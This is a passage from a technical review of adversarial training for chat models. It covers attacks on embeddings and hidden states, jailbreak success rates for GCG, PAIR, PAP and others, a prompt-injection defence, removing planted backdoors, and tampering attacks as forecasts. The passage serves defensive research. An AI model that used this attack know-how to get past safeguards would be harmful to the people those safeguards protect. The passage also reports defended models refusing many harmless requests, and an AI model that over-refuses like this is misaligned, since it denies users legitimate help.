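- DualAT uses $P(x)\cup B(x,\varepsilon)$, so each training attack is either a paraphrase or a perturbation of the original.
- MixAT uses $\{E(x')+\delta:\ x'\in P(x),\ \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$, which puts a ball around every paraphrase. By default, half of its training batches perturb the original request instead.

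The next table gives attack success rates in percent. "Human" refers to jailbreaks written by people, and the last column is the share of harmless requests in XSTest that the model answered. Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden states instead of embeddings. The table includes two Llama3-8B models trained this way, one released by the method's developers and one that Dékány and colleagues trained with the public code.

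| Model and training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human | At least one | Harmless answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Llama3-8B**, none | 45 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 30 | 70 | 7.5 | 5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Latent, released | 22.5 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 63.6 |
| Latent, retrained | 30 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| PAP | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 40 | 70 | 84.4 |
| DualAT | 10 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
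| MixAT | 0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 25 | 40.0 |
| **Zephyr-7B**, none | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CAT, released | 40 | 42.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 | 50.8 |
| Latent, best retrained | 30 | 27.5 | 20 | 15 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| PAP | 2.5 | 15 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 | 74.0 |

On Llama3-8B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but left PAIR's at 70%. An attacker needs only one method to work, and at least one still succeeded 82.5% of the time, down from 90%. Training on paraphrases had the opposite weakness. On Zephyr-7B, it nearly stopped PAP and cut PAIR's success rate to 15%, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. MixAT resisted both kinds of attack and lowered the chance that at least one would succeed to 15%.

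The training sets explain part of this. CAT perturbs inputs within a ball around the original wording, and a paraphrase with different words and a different length lies outside that ball. PAP training covers many wordings, but only as isolated points, so the model may still be vulnerable close to each of them. MixAT covers the region around each of many wordings. DualAT also uses both paraphrases and embedding perturbations, but it never perturbs a paraphrase. It did worse than MixAT in eight of nine comparisons on Zephyr-7B with different proportions of paraphrases.

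Dékány and colleagues also compared a few example prompts. In these examples, paraphrasing a request and then perturbing the paraphrase made it less similar to the original than either change alone did, and more similar to the GCG prompts. This is weak evidence of coverage, because the average similarity between a few prompts doesn't show that one set contains another. A ball around a paraphrase doesn't contain a prompt with a GCG suffix, so coverage can't explain MixAT's resistance to suffixes.

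A better explanation may be that GCG and the embedding attack minimize the same loss. Both search for a change that makes a particular harmful opening more likely. If training makes that opening harder to elicit, the model should resist both attacks. Similarly, training text classifiers on perturbed embeddings protected them against a word attack that also used the embedding gradient. PAIR instead changes how the request is presented. The clearest evidence comes from a version of MixAT that trained only on perturbed paraphrases. Compared with training on unperturbed paraphrases, it reduced GCG's success on Zephyr-7B from 55% to 2.5% and the at-least-one rate from 77.5% to 12.5%.

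Some of these numbers are unstable. Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, and the at-least-one rate varied between 40% and 70%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded less often against the CAT version of Zephyr (10%) than against the R2D2 version (60%), while Dékány and colleagues found the opposite (42.5% and 7.5%). MixAT's at-least-one rate was steadier, between 12.5% and 17.5% over three runs. On a larger set of 240 requests, without GCG, the rate was 6.7% for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT.

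MixAT did almost as well on larger models, with an at-least-one rate of 7.5% on one with 32 billion parameters. On Mistral-7B, however, the rate was still 52.5%. The method also made models refuse more harmless requests. Llama3-8B originally answered 98% of them, but only 40% after MixAT, so part of its resistance comes from refusing anything that looks suspicious. Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. MixAT was cheaper than CAT only because it trained for fewer steps, since each of its steps took about 50% longer. Adding GCG suffixes to the training lowered the at-least-one rate on Zephyr-7B to 7.5% but raised the cost to $80.

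### An unfavourable result for prompt injection

In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI system reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. The model should carry out the user's task and ignore the hidden instruction. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embedding perturbations improve training against this attack.

They started from an existing defence that trains on fixed text injections using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the correct response more likely and the response to the hidden instruction less likely, relative to the original model. They added ten trainable vectors to each injection, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". Before each model update, they optimized these vectors for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. The table shows attack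 success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Position of the added vectors | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random places within the injection | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Between sentences | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| End of the injection | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Training on the fixed text injections alone reduced the rate from 98.1% in the undefended model to 1.8%, lower than in any of the six versions with added vectors. Longer optimization helped at every position but made the model less capable. With ten steps and the vectors between sentences, the model scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 46.7% after training on text alone. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their main models on text injections found by an attacker model.

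The loss of capability is a strong reason not to use these versions, but the attack success rates are weaker evidence. The difference between 1.8% and 2.2% is only about 37 cases out of 9,160, which might be due to variation between training runs. The test also used six fixed text templates, which resemble the fixed injections used in training. When an attacker could try up to 800 times and learn from the results, the model with the 1.8% rate failed 89.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues didn't report results against this kind of attacker for the models trained with added vectors, so those models might resist new attacks better or worse than the text-trained one.

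The choice of test can explain part of the disagreement with MixAT, which also adds perturbations to attacks written in text. In MixAT, the perturbations helped mainly against GCG and human jailbreaks, which were absent from training. If perturbations help mainly against unfamiliar attacks, a test with familiar ones will show the drawbacks of perturbations but little of their benefit.

The tasks also differ. CAT and MixAT always train the model to give the same refusal, whereas a model under prompt injection has to answer each user's request correctly. It must also tell the user's instruction apart from the attacker's, and a perturbation that makes the model more likely to follow the injection may not resemble anything an attacker could write. A third possible cause is the loss. Xhonneux and colleagues found that DPO training became unstable when the frozen original model also received the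 attacked input, so CAPO gives it the clean request. Chen and colleagues describe a DPO loss in which the original model receives the injected input. Training with both losses on the same perturbations would show how much this difference matters.

### A theory of continuous training

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tried to explain mathematically why training on perturbed embeddings helps defend against attacks that use real prompts. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Their model was a linear transformer, which is much simpler than a chat model.

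Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query $x_q$. The labels follow a linear rule $y_i=w^\top x_i$ with a different $w$ for each prompt, and the model has to predict $y_q=w^\top x_q$. It first multiplies every input by an embedding matrix $W$. Training perturbs the resulting embeddings:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\tfrac12\big(\hat y_\theta(Wx_1+\delta_1,\dots,Wx_N+\delta_N;\,Wx_q)-y_q\big)^2.$$

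At test time, the attacker instead changes the last few inputs $x_i$, much as GCG changes the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang proved an upper bound on the model's error under this attack, and the bound falls as the training radius $\varepsilon$ grows.

In this simplified setting, it is easy to choose a ball large enough to contain the attack. If the attacker changes an input by $d$, its embedding moves by $Wd$, whose length is at most $\sigma_{\max}\lVert d\rVert_2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $W$ (the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector). A ball with at least this radius contains the change. The argument doesn't directly apply to a chat model, where replacing a token is a jump of fixed size and a suffix adds new tokens. It gives even less reason to expect protection against paraphrases, which change the whole prompt.

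A falling upper bound also doesn't prove that the error itself falls. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius in experiments with CAPO. In the main text, they associate a larger radius with more robustness and less usefulness, but in the appendix they describe the reverse.

Fu and Wang's bound is lowest when the singular values of $W$ are neither very large nor very small. They therefore added a term to CAT that penalizes the variance of the singular values of a chat model's embedding matrix. In tests on six models with six jailbreak attacks, this gave a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than CAT alone. The result only indirectly supports the theory, since evening out the singular values could also help for reasons that the linear model leaves out.

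## Chat models: training on perturbed hidden states

In *latent adversarial training* (LAT), an adversary shifts the model's hidden states, and the model learns to behave well anyway. The method is meant especially for failures whose trigger nobody can find. One example is a *backdoor*, or trojan, where someone has used the training data to plant a hidden response to a particular phrase or pattern.

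### The case for attacking a deeper layer

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) argues that a network's hidden layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than its inputs do. A backdoor may respond to one phrase among billions but depend on a single direction in the hidden states. An adversary could then perturb the hidden state along that direction without knowing the phrase. Casper and colleagues don't expect real attackers to have access to hidden states, so they use the perturbations only as a stand-in for unknown inputs.

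Suppose a trigger phrase adds 5 units along a direction $v$ at layer 8, and later layers produce harmful text whenever the component along $v$ exceeds 3. On an ordinary prompt the component is 0. An adversary that can move the hidden state by up to 6 units can set off the failure on any prompt, and training can then correct it. This argument needs several assumptions:

- The model represents the trigger at the attacked layer, in much the same way for every prompt.
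- The trigger's state lies within the allowed distance. A limit of 2 units would miss it.
- The search can find it. If later layers compute $\mathrm{relu}(v\cdot h-3)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, the gradient through this term is zero on ordinary prompts and gives no hint of $v$.
- Correcting the model's response to the adversary's perturbation also corrects its response to the real trigger.

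### The algorithm

Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the network up to the attacked layer and $g_\theta$ the rest. LAT solves the usual min-max problem with the perturbation between the two parts:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

One round works as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of prompts and record the hidden states at the chosen layers.
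2. With the weights fixed, run several steps of PGD on $\delta$ within the limit $\varepsilon$.
3. With $\delta$ fixed, change the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the perturbation.
4. For chat models, usually also train on ordinary prompts without a perturbation, to keep the model useful.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical configuration: a limit of 6 on the length of $\delta$, attacks on the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, and 16 attack steps followed by four weight updates. The attack takes most of the computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that even eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of the total.

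The limit $\varepsilon$ is hard to choose because people can't judge a distance between hidden states by eye, as they can a change in brightness. An adversary with access to the last layer would have too much control, since it could set the output directly. Casper and colleagues also kept every perturbed value within the range that the current batch produced. This makes each value plausible on its own, but there may be no real input that produces all of them together.

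Casper and colleagues used the *untargeted* form, in which the adversary only tries to raise the loss on the correct answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a *targeted* form for chat models, in which it pushes towards a particular harmful answer $\hat y$ and away from the refusal $y$ by minimizing

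$$-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid f_\theta(x)+\delta)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big).$$

The model then trains on the same loss with $y$ and $\hat y$ swapped. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results when they attacked several layers at once, each with its own perturbation limit, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers. They perturbed only the prompt's hidden states, not the answer's.

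### Untargeted training on images and text

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in several models and then trained the models further on clean data, which contained no triggers. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbed pixels or word embeddings, and with random perturbations of hidden states.

The image model was a ResNet-50 with eight trojans, four triggered by a small patch and four by a natural feature of the image. The 18 held-out attacks came from the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues. For each method, the researchers varied the perturbation limit and the training time, and plotted the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. LAT produced every point on the best curve. It increased the area under the curve by 68% more than pixel training did for both held-out attacks and patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for natural-feature trojans. Most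 of the pixel-trained models became more vulnerable to the held-out attacks.

LAT's advantage nearly disappeared on text. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's improvement on adversarial examples written by people was 1.1% greater than embedding training's, and its improvement on trojans was 1.0% greater.

The third experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat with eight trojans, each pairing a keyword trigger with a nonsense sentence as the response. LAT removed these trojans better than embedding training on one dataset but worse on another. Under some settings, LAT, embedding training and random perturbations all entrenched the trojans. Trojans therefore remained hard to remove with LAT when both the trigger and the response were unknown.

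### Targeted training against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues started from refusal training, which rewards refusals and penalizes harmful answers. They added embedding perturbations like those of Xhonneux and colleagues, and then hidden-state perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The table shows attack success rates in percent. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. AutoPrompt searches over tokens as GCG does, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. "Cost" is the number of passes through the model, relative to refusal training.

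| Model and training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Llama-2-7B**, none | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | – |
| R2D2 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 6,558 |
| Refusals, embeddings | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 9 |
| **Llama-3-8B**, none | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | – |
| Refusals only | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1 |
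| Refusals, embeddings, hidden states | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 9 |

On Llama-2, adding hidden-state perturbations gave the best average robustness and took the same compute as training with embedding perturbations alone. But embedding perturbations alone had already reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, leaving little room for improvement. The Llama-3 comparison has no embedding-only version, so it can't show which perturbations helped.

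The success rates also depend on the judge. With a different automatic judge, PAIR's success rate against the embedding-trained Llama-2 was 17.7% instead of 3.0%, although the comparison between methods gave similar results. Even with the first judge, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the recorded successes were false positives.

On Llama-3, untargeted LAT was about as effective as targeted LAT, or slightly less so, against most attacks, but it was much less effective against prefilling and GCG. Both attacks try to get the model to begin a harmful answer, which the targeted adversary also tries to do during training.

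He and colleagues found a larger advantage for perturbing hidden states in language models that classify film reviews. GCG succeeded on 2%, 10% and 14% of inputs to three models after LAT, compared with 8%, 35% and 19% after embedding training. However, LAT changed all the weights while embedding training changed fewer than 1%, so the advantage may not come from which layer was perturbed. In the MixAT comparison, latent training also beat embedding training alone.

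### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that the defender knows roughly what the bad behaviour is but not what triggers it. They used five existing chat models that gave harmful answers whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase. They trained each model with DPO to prefer harmless answers on prompts that didn't contain the phrase, both with and without LAT. A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows four of the five models.

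| Trigger | Before, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone is an important control because backdoors can fade during any further training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) includes a model trained only on text without triggers for the same reason. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, DPO alone left most of the five backdoors largely intact and strengthened another. LAT therefore had an effect beyond that of DPO. In most cases, it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point relative to DPO.

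But the trigger still lowered the scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points after LAT. Some of this drop may be a reaction to an odd phrase in the prompt, which testing the trigger on a model without a backdoor could measure. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which safety training fails to remove a backdoor. Their experiment supports this only when the defender can give examples of the bad behaviour. The adversary steered the model towards harmful answers in general, and the backdoors happened to produce harmful answers too.

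### Unlearning and relearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to make models forget. The adversary looks for perturbations that bring the unwanted knowledge back, and the model is trained not to produce it despite them. In a Llama-2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, LAT lowered a score for familiarity with the books from 0.038 to 0.012 when the questions were in Spanish, and from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt contained a summary of the series. The original model scored 0.683 and 0.575 on these two tests. LAT also lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points.

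The goal of a second experiment was to remove hazardous knowledge of biology from Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with a standard method and to 26.9% with LAT added, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But repeatedly retraining the models on two examples, for up to 20 steps, brought accuracy back to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across two unlearning methods and two subjects, retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the network, although LAT made it somewhat harder to recover.

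### Many directions and the choice of layer

A targeted adversary always pushes towards the same kind of harmful answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, replaced the target with a set of 64 directions. They add each direction $v_k$ to the hidden states at layer 10 and measure the average change $c_k$ at layer 20 over a batch of harmful prompts. The adversary then maximizes the *nuclear norm* of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]$, which is the sum of its singular values. Since

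$$\lVert C\rVert_*\le\sum_k\lVert c_k\rVert_2,$$

with equality only when the changes are at right angles to each other, the adversary gains from large changes that are similar across prompts but different across directions. In practice, some directions led to role-play, some to code and some to answers in other languages. The model then trained to refuse harmful prompts under every direction.

The table shows scores from an automatic judge of harmful answers, and lower scores are safer. TAP is a jailbreak that searches through rewritten prompts, and CodeChameleon disguises requests as code. The last column shows the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

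| Model and training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Harmless refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, none | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| **Llama-3-8B**, none | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

Targeted LAT hardly helped against requests disguised as code, which suggests that its perturbations were too uniform. With target-free LAT on Qwen, protection improved as perturbation strength increased to 15. Above 15, protection became slightly worse and the model refused more harmless requests. The best strength for the other two models was only 1.5, so a limit that suits one model may not suit another.

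Casper and colleagues varied the layer they attacked during training. In a 24-layer text classifier, they got the best results at layer 3 and good results at most other early layers. In the ResNet-50, they got their largest gains by attacking the output of the last convolutional block, near the end of the network. He and colleagues instead varied where they placed the defence, a small trainable correction to the hidden states. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, GCG succeeded much more often when the correction came very late, because the attack had already spread through many layers and a small correction couldn't easily undo it. They tested the placement of the defence only in a classifier, and their result doesn't determine which layer to attack during training.

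### Lost usefulness and over-refusal

Two papers from 2026 report much larger side effects from LAT than Sheshadri and colleagues did. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) found that a Llama-2 model trained with LAT complied with 13% of harmless requests, down from 78%, and solved 7.7% of school mathematics problems, down from 24.4%. For Llama-3, the mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 96.2% compliance for their Llama-2 model. The two tests used different requests, but conversation-quality scores also differed widely, so the models or their settings probably differed too.

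*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful. The model refused 53% of them before training and 99% after LAT. A model that refuses nearly everything suspicious will resist most jailbreaks, even if it is no better at recognizing harm.

### Coverage, smoothness or readiness to refuse

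When LAT protects against held-out attacks, it may do so because the perturbed hidden states resemble those that real attacks produce. Training may instead have made the model smoother, meaning less sensitive to small changes of any kind, or more likely to refuse in general.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the perturbations in LAT matter by also training Qwen on the same data without them. Without perturbations, the model learned the refusals fastest but remained much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Training with one targeted direction helped, and training with 64 dissimilar directions helped as much as with 512. They conclude that diversity drives the improvement. Training with 64 similar directions would test this more directly, because going from one direction to 64 changes both their number and their diversity.

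Comparing LAT with training on random perturbations of the same size only partly tests whether smoothness explains LAT's benefit. LAT did clearly better on images, but random perturbations are much weaker than an attack of the same size, so they smooth the model less. A better control would train against an equally strong adversary with an irrelevant aim, such as making the model answer in the wrong language. If this protected against jailbreaks as well as LAT does, smoothness would be enough to explain LAT's protection.

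Le et al. and Merzouk et al. came close to such a test by applying LAT to personality statements instead of harmful requests. For example, the model learns to disagree with "I insult people" while the adversary pushes it to agree. Training on only 66 statements reduced GCG's success rate against Llama-3 from 27% to 0% and TAP's from 26% to 6%. Perturbations around personality statements seem unlikely to cover the hidden states of jailbreak prompts, so LAT can apparently protect a model even when the two don't closely resemble each other. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the protection either, because TAP's success rate rose to 38% when Le et al. reversed the desired answers but kept the same procedure.

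Comparing models that refuse equally many harmless requests helps separate robustness from readiness to refuse. Target-free LAT passes a version of this test. On Qwen and Llama-3, it refused fewer harmless requests than targeted LAT and still did better on nearly every jailbreak. Its training included harmless borderline requests from the same benchmark, though not the test items, and this probably helped it refuse fewer harmless requests. The personality-trained Qwen3-8B refused 66% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, 13 percentage points more than the original model, so readiness to refuse may explain part of its protection.

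Another option is to use a measure that doesn't improve when a model becomes more cautious. Casper and colleagues scored their injury classifier by how well it ranked harmful texts above harmless ones. Flagging more of both doesn't change this score, and LAT's advantage on it was only about 1%. LAT's large gains on images can't come from refusals, because an image classifier can't refuse.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared the hidden states of Llama-2-7B on harmful and harmless requests. After untargeted LAT, two directions accounted for 74% of the variation in the differences, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. When they removed each model's main refusal direction from its hidden states, the embedding-trained model still refused 38% of harmful requests, the original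 20% and the LAT model 17%. LAT had therefore reorganized how the model refuses, but had not made refusal harder to disable by altering the hidden states.

Researchers could test resemblance directly with planted backdoors, because they know the trigger. They could record the hidden states with and without it, check whether the difference fits within $\varepsilon$, and calculate the difference's cosine similarity to the adversary's perturbation, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did for malware. If LAT mainly removed the backdoors with high similarity, coverage would be the likely reason.

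## Chat models: whether attacks on internals forecast attacks by prompt

Latent adversarial training uses attacks on a model's internals to improve it. An evaluator can also run such attacks on a finished model to forecast how well it will resist adversarial prompts that nobody has tried yet. The two uses need different evidence. Training can help even if no prompt produces anything like the internal perturbations, but a forecast is useful only if models that resist internal attacks also tend to resist adversarial prompts.

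Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether attacks on a model's internals predict its vulnerability to prompts. Testing prompts gives only a lower limit on the danger, because the search can miss prompts that work. Che and colleagues wanted a safety margin for language models, similar to the one engineers get by designing buildings for several times the expected load. They used *tampering attacks*, which alter a model's hidden states or weights. Like embedding attacks, these can be carried out against open-weight models, but they are only proxies for attacks on a model behind a text interface.

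### Sixty-five models trained to forget

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods, meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, to the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives an accuracy of 25%, and measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's accuracy.

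They used eleven attacks:

- Five changed the input: GCG, AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR, an introduction written by hand, and BEAST, which searches for added text that the model considers probable.
- Two shifted the embeddings or the hidden states at layer 5.
- Four changed the weights. One deleted the least important 15% of them (*pruning*), one trained the model briefly on Wikipedia text, and two trained it briefly on biology papers. Of these last two, one changed all the weights and the other only a small added set.

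Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so it could not simply push the model towards one particular answer. The tampering attacks also took little compute. Che and colleagues count at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the model for a fine-tuning attack, and at least 5,120 forward passes for GCG.

Success rates for different attacks rose and fell together to a considerable extent. In a principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements with a few combined scores, three components explained 89% of the variation across models and attacks. If the eleven attacks had varied equally and independently, three components would have explained only about 27%. However, the analysis centred the scores but apparently did not put them on a common scale, so the attacks with the largest effects count most. The first component mainly separates the two biology fine-tuning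 attacks from the rest.

Embedding attacks, hidden-state attacks, pruning and training on Wikipedia text tended to correlate with the input attacks. These correlations were generally weaker than those among the input attacks, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. To predict the success of one input attack, an evaluator will therefore usually do better with another input attack than with one of these tampering attacks.

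Some correlation follows from the design. A version saved early in training has forgotten little, so no attack can raise its accuracy much, whereas a version at 26% leaves room for every attack to succeed. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by weighting each model by its unlearning score,

$$\frac{(A_0-A)-(U_0-U)}{A_0-0.25},$$

where $A$ is accuracy on the hazardous questions, $U$ is an average of scores for general usefulness, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. The best method lost 0.44 in accuracy and 0.01 in usefulness, so its score was $0.43/0.45$, or about 0.96. Versions that had forgotten little scored near 0 and had almost no influence on the correlations.

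### A cautious estimate and a harder test

An evaluator may also want an estimate that errs on the side of caution. The stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. However, a new input attack could break this pattern, because changing the weights is not guaranteed to recover at least as much knowledge as every possible prompt.

The UK government's AI Security Institute provided a proprietary input attack as a harder test. Only the researchers affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Correlations with this attack's success were weaker than with the other input attacks, but still clear for pruning and training on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning matched or beat the new attack on 60 of the 65 models, so the cautious estimate failed on five models, compared with one for the attacks the researchers had chosen themselves.

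Che and colleagues also kept the attacks the same and changed the questions, using the institute's separate test of biology knowledge. Accuracy on the original questions had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy on this test. After the researchers controlled for ordinary accuracy, most tampering attacks added little information, though pruning and Wikipedia training were again exceptions. A forecast for new attacks on the same task may therefore not hold for a different task.

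### How loose the estimate can be

The next table compares the strongest attack of each kind on the best version from each of six methods. It leaves out two methods that damaged the models so badly that their output was often not fluent. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Method | How it suppresses the knowledge | No attack | Best input attack | Best internal attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
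| RMU | disturbs hidden states on hazardous text | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with LAT | does the same against attacks on hidden states | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | makes those hidden states resemble random noise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | trains the model to write as if it lacked the knowledge | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RR | moves those hidden states in unrelated directions | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| PB&J | removes directions that the knowledge depends on | 31 | 32 | 64 |

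Internal attacks raised accuracy to between 57% and 71%, while input attacks raised it to between 28% and 39%. The original model scored 70% without an attack. An evaluator who skipped the internal attacks and assumed that every model still knew as much as the original would also have had a cautious estimate in all six cases.

The methods also rank differently under internal attacks than under input attacks. RMU was the most resistant to internal attacks but came fourth against input attacks, while RR was the most resistant to input attacks and second-worst against internal ones. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU made it less resistant to both kinds of attack, although this compares only one version of each.

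Attacks on internals and attacks by prompt partly measure different things. A single weight update on non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One update on such text can hardly have taught a model that much hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This result doesn't show whether any prompt can elicit that knowledge.

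### Predicting the worst case

Che and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the success of the strongest input attack on each model from the success of a few other attacks. To imitate an unfamiliar model, they held out all versions from one unlearning method at a time. In their main comparison, they also withheld one input attack at a time from the predictors. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case success was 0.77 using only input attacks and 0.83 when they could also use internal attacks. Adding internal attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of input attacks.

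The gain from 0.77 to 0.83 may be partly due to selection. Che and colleagues report the best result over all combinations of attacks, including those of input attacks alone, so allowing more attacks could not have made the reported result worse. There are only five ways to choose four attacks from the five available input attacks, but 330 once six internal attacks are added. They also point out that each of the five best sets of three predictors contained an internal attack, but with six attacks of each kind, about 91% of all possible sets of three contain at least one.

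Che and colleagues think their comparison probably understates the value of internal attacks. The two strongest input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, so when one is withheld, the other is an excellent substitute. A future attack may not resemble any known attack so closely. The argument is reasonable, and the institute's attack was the best available test of it. Most of the internal attacks lost much of their predictive value in that test.

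### Nine refusal models

The researchers repeated the comparison for jailbreaks with nine versions of Llama-3-8B. Eight refuse harmful requests, most of them after extra training to do so, and the ninth complies with anything. This time they found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and input attacks. Nine models are too few to rule one out, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual 5% significance level. Fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best input attack on every model except the one that already complied.

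The success of tampering attacks did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that spreads its attempt over several turns of a conversation, but it did not tend to exceed Cascade's. So even in this small set, internal attacks were informative about one kind of input attack but not clearly about others.

All these models, including the 65 in the main experiment, derive from Llama-3-8B. The 65 are also far from independent, because eight successive versions from one training run are very similar. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat their $p$-values as formal tests. The sample may provide an amount of evidence closer to that from eight or nine independent models than from 65. *TamperBench* (2026) has since applied tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including models outside the Llama family. Measuring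 prompt attacks on a collection like this would give a much better test of whether one kind of attack forecasts the other.

### Why a steered hidden state matches no prompt

*Steering* means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it reads and writes. With $F$ for the part of the network up to the chosen layer, the steered state at position $i$ is

$$\tilde r_i=F(\tilde r_{<i},s_i;\Theta)+\lambda v,$$

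where $\tilde r_{<i}$ are the earlier states, $s_i$ is the current token, $\Theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The usual choice for $v$ is the average hidden state over one set of prompts minus the average over a contrasting set. If the sets are harmful and harmless requests, subtracting the vector can make a model stop refusing.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt. They conclude that success with steering is not evidence that any prompt would have the same effect. Their proof extends a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. It works roughly as follows:

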